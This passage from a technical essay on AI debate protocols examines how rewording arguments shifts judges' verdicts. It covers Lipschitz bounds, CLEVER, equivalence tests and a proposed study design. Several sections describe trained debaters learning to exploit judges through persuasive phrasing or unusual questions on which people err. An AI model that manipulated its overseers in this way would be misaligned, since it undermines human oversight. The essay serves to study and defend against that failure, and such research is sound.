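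A more cautious approach is to subtract the largest plausible noise from each difference. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, do this for machines whose inputs and outputs engineers can measure only within known limits. For rewordings, their formula becomes

*L* estimate = largest value of (|difference in shares| − *e*) / (*s* + *h*)

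Here *e* is the most that noise could have added to the difference, and *h* is the most by which the edit size could be too low. *h* allows for rating errors when people rate the edit sizes, and is zero when the edit size is a word count. If every value is negative, the estimate is zero.

The noise in a share of verdicts has no useful fixed limit, so the experimenter has to choose an *e* that will probably be large enough. With 40 edits and 400 judges per wording, an *e* of 11 points has about a 95% chance of covering the noise in all 40 differences. A five-point difference is smaller than *e*, so it contributes nothing. A 15-point difference from an edit of size 0.4 gives (0.15 − 0.11)/0.4 ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.375 before the subtraction. With ten times as many judges, *e* falls to 3.5 points and the result rises to about 0.29.

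### Why data support a lower bound but not an upper one

Even without noise, the largest ratio in an experiment would usually be below the true maximum, because the worst rewording may not be among those tested. Suppose one paraphrase in 1,000 contains a phrase that strongly sways judges. An experiment with 100 randomly chosen paraphrases has a 90% chance of missing it.

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that we can't put an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant from data unless we have sampled every possible input. Data can still support a lower confidence bound, which is what the proof constructs, despite its title. The method works as follows:

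1. Pick a candidate constant λ.
2. Among all functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most λ, find the one that fits the observed averages best.
3. Add up its distances from those averages, measured in standard errors.
4. Reject λ if the total is larger than noise alone would produce 95% of the time.

The smallest λ that survives is the lower bound.

Suppose Alice's share falls from 62% to 47% after an edit of size 0.4, with 400 judges per wording. The observed ratio is 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. With two texts, noise can account for about 3.16 standard errors in total, or about eight of the 15 points. The wording must account for the other seven, so the researcher can be 95% confident that *L* is at least 0.07/0.4, or about 0.18.

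Keslin proved that the bound approaches the true constant as the number of randomly chosen inputs grows. The proof assumes normally distributed noise. Single verdicts are yes or no, but shares of 400 verdicts are close enough to normal that this assumption is a minor concern.

The bound can be very weak when an experiment covers many unrelated arguments. With 80 texts, the total allowance for noise is about 73 standard errors, which is more than the whole range from 0% to 100%, so a phrase that reversed every verdict on one argument could go unnoticed. Subtracting a noise bound from each pair separately, as in Jin and colleagues' formula, works better for finding isolated phrases.

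Keslin suggests that allowing a larger error rate makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant. This doesn't produce an upper bound in the usual sense, because the method sets a maximum but no minimum on how often the estimate is too high.

A high quantile is easier to bound from above. If a researcher draws 59 rewordings at random from a pool and all have a ratio below 0.5, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the pool do too, because 0.95⁵⁹ is less than 0.05. Making the same claim about 99% of the pool takes 299 rewordings. Both sample sizes assume that the ratios contain no noise, and neither result limits what a debater could gain by finding a rewording in the remaining 5% or 1%.

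Whatever the data, *L* can't exceed 20, because a verdict shift can't exceed 1 and the smallest edit has size 0.05. This upper bound is useless in practice because it allows a one-word edit to reverse every verdict.

### Extrapolating to the worst edit

Global optimization is the search for a function's highest or lowest point. Several researchers in the field proposed estimating the function's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the largest observed slope by a safety factor. *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990) describes a class of functions for which this procedure misses the best point, however large the factor. If the experiment hasn't sampled near the steep part of the function, multiplying the slopes found elsewhere may not help.

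Another approach uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations. If we take many samples and keep the largest value from each, the distribution of those maxima can approach only a few standard shapes as the samples grow. One of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end:

*G*(*y*) = exp(−((*a* − *y*)/*b*)<sup>*c*</sup>) for *y* below *a*

*G*(*y*) is the probability that a maximum is no larger than *y*, and *b* and *c* control the distribution's spread and shape. The endpoint *a* estimates the largest value that could occur, even if nobody has observed it. *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (Wood and Zhang, 1996) applied this idea to slopes between pairs of points on functions of one variable.

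*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to image classifiers in a method called CLEVER, which estimates how far an image can change before a classifier might give it a different label. If the classifier's top label leads another by *g*, the other can't overtake it within a distance of *g*/*L*. Similarly, if Alice has 62% of verdicts and *L* is 0.2, she keeps her majority for any edit smaller than 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. Underestimating *L* makes this safe distance too large.

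CLEVER picks 1,024 random points near an image, calculates the gradient, or local slope, at each, and keeps the steepest slope. It does this 500 times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. The fit was good for nearly all the images. Weng and colleagues checked the estimated safe distances against attacks, which search for a small change to an image that alters its label. For two large classifiers, an attack succeeded inside the supposedly safe distance for at most 4% of images. For a third, Inception-v3, an attack succeeded for as many as 25%, though usually only slightly inside that distance.

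Wood and Zhang's method, which uses slopes between pairs of points, did much worse on image classifiers. For one small network, attacks changed the label at an average distance of 0.372. CLEVER estimated a safe distance of 0.146, while Wood and Zhang's method gave 2.497, nearly seven times the average distance at which attacks succeeded. Two random points in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely differ in the steepest direction, so the slopes between them are too shallow.

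This is a problem for measuring human judges, whose verdicts have no gradient that an experimenter can calculate. The experimenter can only compare pairs of texts, which can differ in many ways. The comparisons are also noisy. For one-word edits with 400 judges per wording, noise alone gives the ratios a standard deviation of 0.69, so the fitted endpoint would mainly reflect the noise.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample rounds each input before it reaches the classifier, which turns a smooth slope into a staircase. Almost every random point lands on a flat step, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the classifier as extremely robust, even though crossing the edge of a step can change the result. Replacing the vertical edges with very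 narrow ramps satisfies CLEVER's mathematical assumptions, but random samples still almost never land on a ramp.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the method is for designers who can see inside a network and so can ignore the rounding step when calculating gradients. When the researchers did this with a large network, rounding no longer made it look more robust. For one set of labels, the average safe distance fell from 0.356 to 0.262.

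That reply doesn't help with human judges, who may respond to words much as Goodfellow's staircase responds to inputs. Most synonyms might make no difference, while "abandoned" loses Alice several points. Even when an AI judge's internal workings are available, gradients describe gradual changes in the numbers that represent words, but a debater can only replace one word with another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still lists CLEVER as a way to estimate Lipschitz constants, but the method gives only an informed guess about *L*, and the true value could be higher.

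### How much data the worst case requires

Researchers can say more about the maximum if they assume that the slope changes gradually. Between two tested points, the function then has no room for a sudden jump. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, worked out how many samples are needed under this assumption. Suppose inputs vary along *d* dimensions, each of length *M*, and let *B* limit how fast the slope can change. Without noise, estimating the constant to within ε takes at least

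*n* = (*C* × *M* × *B* / ε)<sup>*d*</sup>

samples, where *C* is a number that doesn't depend on ε. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², the requirement grows in proportion to

σ² × *M*<sup>*d*</sup> × *B*<sup>*d*+2</sup> × log(*MB*/ε) / ε<sup>*d*+4</sup>

as ε becomes small. This second result assumes random sampling and concerns finding the place where the function is steepest. Huang and colleagues' regression method achieves both rates, so no other method can improve on them by more than a constant factor.

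The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error, ignoring the slowly changing logarithm.

| Dimensions along which wording varies | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

An experimenter might manage one or two dimensions of rewording, such as formality and length, but with ten, halving the error would require over 16,000 times as many verdicts. Verdicts would also have to change smoothly along each dimension. They might do so as formality increases, but not if a single word, such as "abandoned," makes them jump.

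### Whether a useful constant exists

Adding "never" to Alice's sentence would reverse its meaning, making it "the researchers never left them out of the analysis." If this edit cut her share of verdicts from 62% to 12%, the ratio would be 0.50/0.05 = 10. The judges would be right to change their verdicts, since Alice would no longer be describing a flaw.

Any constant that covers all edits would therefore have to be at least 10. For the "abandoned" version, which has a size of 0.25, a constant of 10 would allow a shift of up to 2.5, although no shift can exceed 1. A finite *L* always exists when every edit has some minimum size, but an *L* that covers both "never" and "abandoned" isn't a useful description of either.

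One solution is to define *L* only over meaning-preserving edits. The constant then depends on the people who decide which edits qualify. If they accept an edit that drops a "perhaps," judges will rightly respond to the change in meaning, and that will raise *L*. Small changes can also accumulate. Checkers might accept replacing "quit" with "left," then "left" with "was absent from," and so on, until the argument is about students who only missed an exam. Checkers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version.

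The other solution is to measure edits on a scale of meaning, on which "never" counts as a large change. As discussed earlier, such a scale gives pure rewordings a size near zero, so *L* would become enormous if judges responded to wording at all. Using two scales avoids both problems. If *s*<sub>*w*</sub> is the difference in wording and *s*<sub>*m*</sub> the rated difference in meaning, the researcher can look for two constants that satisfy

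δ ≤ *L*<sub>*w*</sub>*s*<sub>*w*</sub> + *L*<sub>*m*</sub>*s*<sub>*m*</sub>

Suppose *L*<sub>*w*</sub> is 0.2 and *L*<sub>*m*</sub> is 0.6. The "abandoned" version has a wording size of 0.25 and a meaning size of zero, so its shift can be at most five points. The "never" version has a wording size of 0.05 and a meaning size of 1, so its shift can be up to 61 points. A good judge has a low *L*<sub>*w*</sub> but still responds strongly to meaning.

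This approach can also use edits that people would otherwise reject as ambiguous, such as "did not take the exam" in place of "quit the trial before the exam," but it relies on accurate ratings of meaning. If raters overlook a small loss of certainty that changes judges' verdicts, the analysis will wrongly attribute the change to the wording.

### Counting sensitive places instead

*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) proposes a measure called **block sensitivity**, which doesn't need a scale of edit size. It roughly counts the separate parts of a text that could each change the answer if rewritten alone. The fractional block sensitivity used in debate proofs has the same mathematical origins, but the parts that change are answers to subclaims rather than words.

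Let *f*(*x*) be the answer to text *x*, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a group of words *P*, the subset sensitivity is the variance of *f* when a language model fills in *P* with likely alternatives and everything else stays the same:

*s*(*f*, *x*, *P*) = Var(*f*(*X*)), where *X* matches *x* outside *P*

Block sensitivity divides the words into non-overlapping groups, adds up the groups' sensitivities and takes the largest total that any division can produce:

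*bs*(*f*, *x*) = max Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*(*f*, *x*, *P*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Changing groups of words matters because single words may be redundant. When a model replaced one adjective in the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie," it repeatedly substituted other positive ones, so the rating didn't change. Replacing the whole phrase could make the review negative. This review had a block sensitivity of 0.93. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88 because changing any of three separate parts could reverse its rating.

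There are too many possible groups of words to test them all, so Hahn and colleagues tested mainly short runs of neighboring words and larger sections of the text, which gives a lower bound on sensitivity. On 20 short reviews, this shortcut reduced the average estimate from 1.59 to 1.35 but kept the reviews in nearly the same order. Across 15 language tasks, sensitivity was low for simple judgments, such as whether a review is positive, and higher for tasks that need reasoning, such as whether one statement follows from another.

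Hahn and colleagues tested the measure on human labels. In one experiment, two or three people labeled each altered version of 60 film reviews and 30 reasoning problems. Sensitivity calculated from their labels correlated with sensitivity calculated from a model's labels at 0.85 for the reviews and 0.91 for the reasoning problems, where the human values were somewhat lower. In another experiment, 30 people looked for separate sets of words that they could change to reverse the answer. They found more such sets in texts with higher model-based sensitivity.

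These people labeled short texts rather than judging debates. The measure also mixes changes of wording with changes of meaning, and most of the sensitivity it measured was probably appropriate, since a review should get a different rating if "funny" becomes "bleak." An experimenter studying rewording would have to allow only replacements that preserve meaning.

Alice's sentence has three parts with such replacements: "quit" or "abandoned," "researchers" or "authors," and "left them out of" or "excluded them from." Suppose that changing each part alone shifts verdicts by four, one and two percentage points, respectively. These shifts double on the scale from −1 to 1, to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.04. If both versions of each part are equally likely, the variances are 0.0016, 0.0001 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.0021.

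This total doesn't limit how far any one edit can move verdicts, so it can't replace *L* in a guarantee. It also gives little weight to rare replacements. If one alternative in 100 reversed every verdict and the rest had no effect, the variance would be only 0.04 out of a possible 1, but a debater could choose that alternative every time.

Noise also inflates estimates of block sensitivity. With 400 judges per version, sampling error would add about 0.0012 to the estimated variance of each part, or 0.0035 for all three, which is more than the true total. The experimenter would have to subtract this excess, as when estimating a ratio.

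## Testing measured shifts against the tolerances of debate protocols

Once researchers have measured how far rewording moves verdicts, they can work out whether a debate protocol can tolerate shifts of that size. The published proofs do not state a tolerance for rewording, so the limits, sample sizes and study design below are newly derived from the proofs' conditions.

### A loose limit and a strict one

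In doubly-efficient debate, as shown earlier, an output probability of 2/3 stays above 1/2 after rewording if *K*δ is below 1/6, where *K* is the machine Lipschitz constant and δ is the largest verdict shift. If *K* = 1, verdicts can shift by up to 16.7 percentage points.

The debate's own errors use up part of that margin. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, an honest Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² when her claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is false. If the debaters and the raters all use the reworded questions, rewording can worsen each figure as follows:

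true claim: (2/3 − 1/150 − *K*δ) × (49/50)² stays above 1/2 if *K*δ < 0.139

false claim: 2/5 + *K*δ stays below 1/2 if *K*δ < 0.1

A protocol needs both, so the safer limit on *K*δ is 1/10.

The strict limit comes from the dispute check, in which Alice loses if her predicted probability differs from the raters' share by 1/(600*K*) or more. The proof reserves half of this allowance for Alice's prediction error and half for sampling error, leaving none for shifts caused by wording. If rewording moves the verdict probability by 1/(600*K*), even a perfect prediction fails about half the time, and with a larger shift it nearly always fails. In practice there is a little room for such shifts, because sampling error is smaller than the proof allows. At *K* = 1, the standard error of 19.9 million answers is about 0.011 percentage points, compared with the 0.083 reserved for sampling error.

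| *K* | Output limit, 1/(6*K*) | With the debate's own errors, 1/(10*K*) | Dispute limit, 1/(600*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 points | 10 points | 0.17 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1 point | 0.017 points |
| 100 | 0.17 points | 0.1 points | 0.0017 points |

The dispute limit matters only when raters see a question worded differently from the one Alice made her prediction about. This could happen if developers translate the question for some raters or shorten it to fit a reward model's input.

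### Showing that a shift is small

Finding no significant shift does not show that the shift is within a protocol's limit. Suppose the limit is ten points, and 17 of 30 judges side with Alice on one wording and 14 of 30 on another. The ten-point difference is not statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −11 to 31 points, so the true shift could be about three times the limit.

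*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without testing the whole population. Researchers can instead run an **equivalence test**, which shows whether the difference is smaller than a margin they set beforehand. For lower back pain, one margin is 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. Studies of debate can use the protocol's tolerance as the margin.

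*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a method that uses two one-sided tests. One can rule out a shift of at least *m* toward Alice, and the other can rule out a shift of at least *m* away from her. Ruling out both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. Suppose 80 of 154 judges side with Alice on one wording and 76 of 154 on the other. The interval runs from −6.8 to 12.0 points, so the experiment establishes equivalence for a margin *m* of 16.7 points but not for one of 10 points.

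If the true shift is zero, the number of judges per version needed for an 80% chance of success is about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*²

The table assumes verdict probabilities near 50%, which require the most judges.

| Margin | In points | Judges per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16.7 | 154 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 428 |
| 1/60 | 1.67 | 15,400 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 42,800 |
| 1/600 | 0.17 | 1.5 million |

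Conventions differ between fields. The formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* divides the 5% risk between the two tests, which raises the first figure from 154 to 189. The required number of judges also grows if wording has a real effect. If the true probabilities are 62% and 57%, showing that the shift is below ten points takes about 1,190 judges per version instead of 428.

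Several verdicts from one judge who reads every debate in the same wording provide less information than the same number of verdicts from different judges. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* corrects for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, where *c* is the number of verdicts per judge and *r* is the correlation between them. With 16 debates per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.75. Having every judge read half of their debates in each wording avoids most of this increase.

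Human experiments can therefore test the output limit when *K* is near 1, but they cannot realistically test the dispute limit. Researchers could test that limit on a reward model instead, because they can sample it millions of times or, in many cases, read its probability directly.

### Errors that grow from level to level

In debates that break a claim into subclaims, the relevant limit is on how many answers rewording reverses. As before, treat the majority view of the judge pool as the answer to each question. If every level is ρ-stable with ρ = 4, and each bottom-level answer is wrong with probability at most 2%, the bound grows as follows:

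- one level up: 4 × 2% = 8%
- two levels up: 4 × 8% = 32%
- three levels up: 4 × 32% = 128%

A bound above 100% guarantees nothing about the final answer, though the answer may still be right almost every time. To keep the bound at or below 50%, the bottom-level error can be at most 12.5% with one level, 3.1% with two and 0.8% with three.

The bound assumes that errors occur in the most damaging combination. In the drug example, where 40 of 60 studies support the claim, judges would have to misjudge ten of the supporting studies to remove the majority. If they misjudged each supporting study independently 2% of the time, this would happen about once in 200 million reviews. But a phrase that misleads judges about one study may mislead them about many others, and a debater that has learned the phrase will use it repeatedly. Researchers should therefore check whether the same edit reverses several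 answers within one argument.

Li and colleagues' protocol has a lower tolerance than the growth of errors suggests. They assume the human's answer at the bottom is correct, so an honest Alice never loses, and a single loss shows that her claim is false. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the protocol takes about 290 runs to catch a false claim with 99% probability. If wording reversed the human's answer in 1% of runs, an honest Alice would lose at least one of those runs about 95% of the time. Keeping that risk below 5% would require reversals in fewer than one run in 5,600.

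A more forgiving rule would count Alice's losses over many runs. She would lose at least one run in 64 (1.6%) when defending a false claim, and 1% of runs when honest. Telling these rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 4,500 runs.

Chen, Kalai and Xi's robustness condition allows a simpler check. It requires the output to stay the same when a fraction ε of the human answers change. The conclusion of the review of 60 studies stays the same under any nine changes, so ε is 15%. Researchers could reword all 60 questions and count the reversed answers. Nine or fewer reversals would leave the conclusion unchanged, whichever studies they affected.

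### Assuming that few answers are wrong

Stable answers can still be wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to an oracle that gets some questions wrong.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, although nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may therefore replace human answers with his own for at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

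Bob's rule for choosing which answers to reject could be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob:

1. Alice and Bob receive the question under debate.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Given any question for the human judges, Cliff decides whether to reject their answer. He returns to his saved state after each decision, so he can't adjust later decisions to fit earlier ones.
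3. The protocol tests Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever Cliff rejects a human answer, Bob supplies a new one.

Irving notes that Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance, and does not yet know how to build up his decisions gradually during the debate.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai objected that experiments can't verify ε, because many of the questions we want people to answer have no known correct answers to check against. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Where more time, expertise or teamwork makes answers more accurate, researchers who know μ can compare ordinary answers with the better ones. Otherwise, developers can increase ε until the protocol stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing." It finds the largest error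 rate at which the protocol still makes useful progress, but people may err more often than that.

Dai also asked what kinds of argument could survive such errors. Suppose μ covers all the questions that people normally receive about scientific studies, and ε is 2%. A caffeine review's 100 studies are such a small part of the whole that they could all fall within that 2%. Bob sees the question before the protocol copies him, so Cliff could reject every answer about caffeine, and Alice would have no human judgments left to support her. Measuring ε on the review's questions would prevent this, but researchers would then need to know how often people are wrong about those questions.

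There is little evidence on whether rewording arguments shifts judges' verdicts by more than debate protocols can tolerate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid too little attention to the human judgments on which alignment depends. They list biased, context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks.

### What flips reveal about error

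Rewording experiments can partly answer Dai's first objection. If two wordings deserve the same verdict and a judge gives them opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Let *e*(*x*) and *e*(*x*′) be the error rates on the two wordings and *f* the flip rate. Then

[*e*(*x*) + *e*(*x*′)] / 2 ≥ *f* / 2

Suppose rewording reverses the majority answer on a fraction *f* = 6% of questions. Averaged over the two wordings, at least *f*/2 = 3% of the answers are wrong, so the error rate can't be as low as 2% for both. If the meaning checks missed differences that justify different verdicts in a fraction *q* of the pairs, the bound falls to (*f* − *q*)/2.

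This method can show that a proposed ε is too low, but not that it is high enough, because it doesn't detect cases where a judge gives the same wrong answer to both wordings. In the AI agent test described earlier, GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 44 of 285 records, which implies an average error rate of at least 7.7%, but its actual error rate was about 38%.

Random flips count toward the bound because they also leave one verdict wrong. Researchers should therefore subtract the repeat flip rate when isolating the effect of wording, but not when estimating how often individual verdicts are wrong.

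When many judges read the same text, their disagreement gives a tighter lower bound on the error rate than the flip rate does. If 62 of 100 judges side with Alice on the "quit" version and 38 with Bob, at least 38% are wrong, whoever is right. The 25% flip rate implies an error rate of only at least 12.5%. The flip rate is more useful when researchers have many questions but only one answer to each wording.

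### Misjudged debates in training

Wrong verdicts do further damage when debaters learn from them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides. In each round, the debaters propose an answer to a new question, argue for and against it, and receive the judge's verdict, but they never see the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count the wrong answers the debaters propose.

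Suppose the best strategy makes at most *d* mistakes when the judge is reliable. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for some problems, *k* misjudged rounds force the debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*. They also found a randomized strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after most guesses, *k* false answers add only about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so the learner's error rate can approach the rate of false feedback. In debate, the error rate may never fall that low.

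If wording causes judges to misjudge 100 of 10,000 training debates and *d* is 10, then *k* × *d* is 1,000 and the upper bound is 16,000. Because this is more than the 10,000 debates, the bound provides no guarantee.

One example shows how this can happen. Every question has the same answer, either yes or no. Each debate consists of one of four possible pairs of arguments, and for each question one of the pairs leads the judge to the wrong verdict, but the debaters don't know which. If the judge makes no other errors, the debaters can keep their average number of mistakes below nine, however long training lasts. If the judge also misjudges *k* rounds on average, the questions and errors can be arranged so that the debaters make at least 1.5*k* mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use.

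Lechner and colleagues designed these problems to be difficult, and their debaters cooperate to find the right answer. The results therefore don't predict how much rewording would harm the training of competing debaters. They do show that a low rate of misjudged debates doesn't guarantee a low rate of wrong answers after training.

### From average shifts to the largest one

The Lipschitz condition depends on the largest shift on any question, but experiments mostly estimate averages, which can be small even when a few shifts are very large. The average of δ² does limit how common large shifts can be. If verdicts shifted by ten points or more on 10% of questions, the average of δ² would be at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so an average below 0.001 means that verdicts shift that much on fewer than 10% of questions. Researchers can estimate this average by subtracting the part due to noise, as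 described earlier.

For a short plan, the average shift can limit the change in the output. Suppose a plan asks *T* fixed questions once each. Its output can change only if at least one answer changes, so the output moves by no more than the sum of the shifts, which is *T* times their average. With five questions and an average shift of two points, the output moves by at most ten points, even if one question accounts for the whole shift. With 100 questions, the same limit requires an average of 0.1 points. The average must cover the plan's own questions, not a sample of others.

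### Unusual questions from trained debaters

Debaters may also steer judges toward questions that people rarely encounter. Irving distinguishes the distribution of questions that people normally receive from the distribution that trained debaters produce. People might be wrong about 2% of the questions they normally receive, but if debaters learned to make those questions 50 times as common, the error rate could rise to 100%.

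Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and protocols, training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do. The word limits that prevented this in their experiments also made it harder for the critic to explain subtle errors. Their judge was an AI model similar to the debaters, so people judging much more capable systems might face different problems.

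Researchers can find out which questions trained debaters produce by running the debaters, so they should test wording effects on arguments from the final debaters rather than on arguments written for the experiment or collected early in training. If developers use the results to train the debaters further, the questions may change again, and researchers will need to test a new sample.

### A complete study of the caffeine debates

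Suppose developers have trained Alice and Bob to debate whether studies of caffeine and learning have clear flaws. Each debate puts one question to the judges, so *K* is 1 and the limit is ten points. The researchers want to know whether rewording Alice's argument usually keeps the verdict shift within that limit. They could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting any verdicts, write down the claim to be tested, which is that fewer than 10% of the debates shift by ten points or more. The claim holds if the average of δ² is below 0.001.
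2. Stop training, have the debaters argue about several hundred studies, and draw 72 debates at random. Use 64 for the test and eight as controls.
3. For each test debate, ask a language model from a different family to reword Alice's argument in several ways. It must leave unchanged any words that Bob quotes and keep the length within 10% of the original.
4. Show each rewording beside the original to three people who won't serve as judges, without telling them which is which. Keep the rewordings that all three say deserve the same verdict as the original, and pick one at random.
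5. In each control debate, make a short edit that should reverse the verdict, such as changing "Forty" to "Four," and have the same people confirm it.
6. Recruit 4,000 judges from the pool that the protocol will use. Each judge reads 16 test debates, eight in each wording, and two controls, one original and one edited. Nobody reads two versions of the same debate. Assign the debates and their order at random, and use the protocol's own instructions and layout.
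7. For each test debate, square the difference between the two shares of verdicts. Then subtract *p*(1 − *p*)/499 for each version, where *p* is the observed share, to remove sampling noise.
8. Average the results over the 64 debates. Calculate a 90% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling both debates and judges.

Each version of each debate receives 500 verdicts. The decision rule is:

| Result | Decision |
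|---|---|
| Control verdicts move by less than 20 points on average in the right direction | Discard the result, because the judges are not responding enough to content |
| Interval entirely below 0.001 | Accept the claim |
| Interval entirely above 0.001 | Reject this route to the guarantee |
| Interval includes 0.001 | Collect more debates, following a plan set in advance |

Suppose Alice wins 62% of verdicts with "quit" and 57% with "abandoned." The 90% interval for this shift runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the debate narrowly fails an equivalence test on its own. Its squared difference is 0.0025. The researchers subtract about 0.0010 for noise and include the remaining 0.0015 in the average. That value is above the limit, but the claim can still pass if most of the other debates shift less. An overall average of 0.0005 with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0009 would be enough.

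Passing the test could still leave up to 10% of debates unprotected, and the result would apply only to randomly chosen rewordings. To test a debater that searches for persuasive wording, the researchers could have AI judges read 20 approved rewordings of each argument and pick the one that shifts their verdicts most. People should still give the final verdicts, because Carro and colleagues found that debate affects human and AI judges differently.

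If rewording moved every debate by two points, the claim would pass this study's test about 80% of the time. If it moved every debate by three points, the claim would pass only about 10% of the time, even though every shift would be well below the ten-point limit, because the average squared shift of 0.0009 would be too close to the threshold of 0.001. At ten minutes per debate, the judges would need 12,000 hours.
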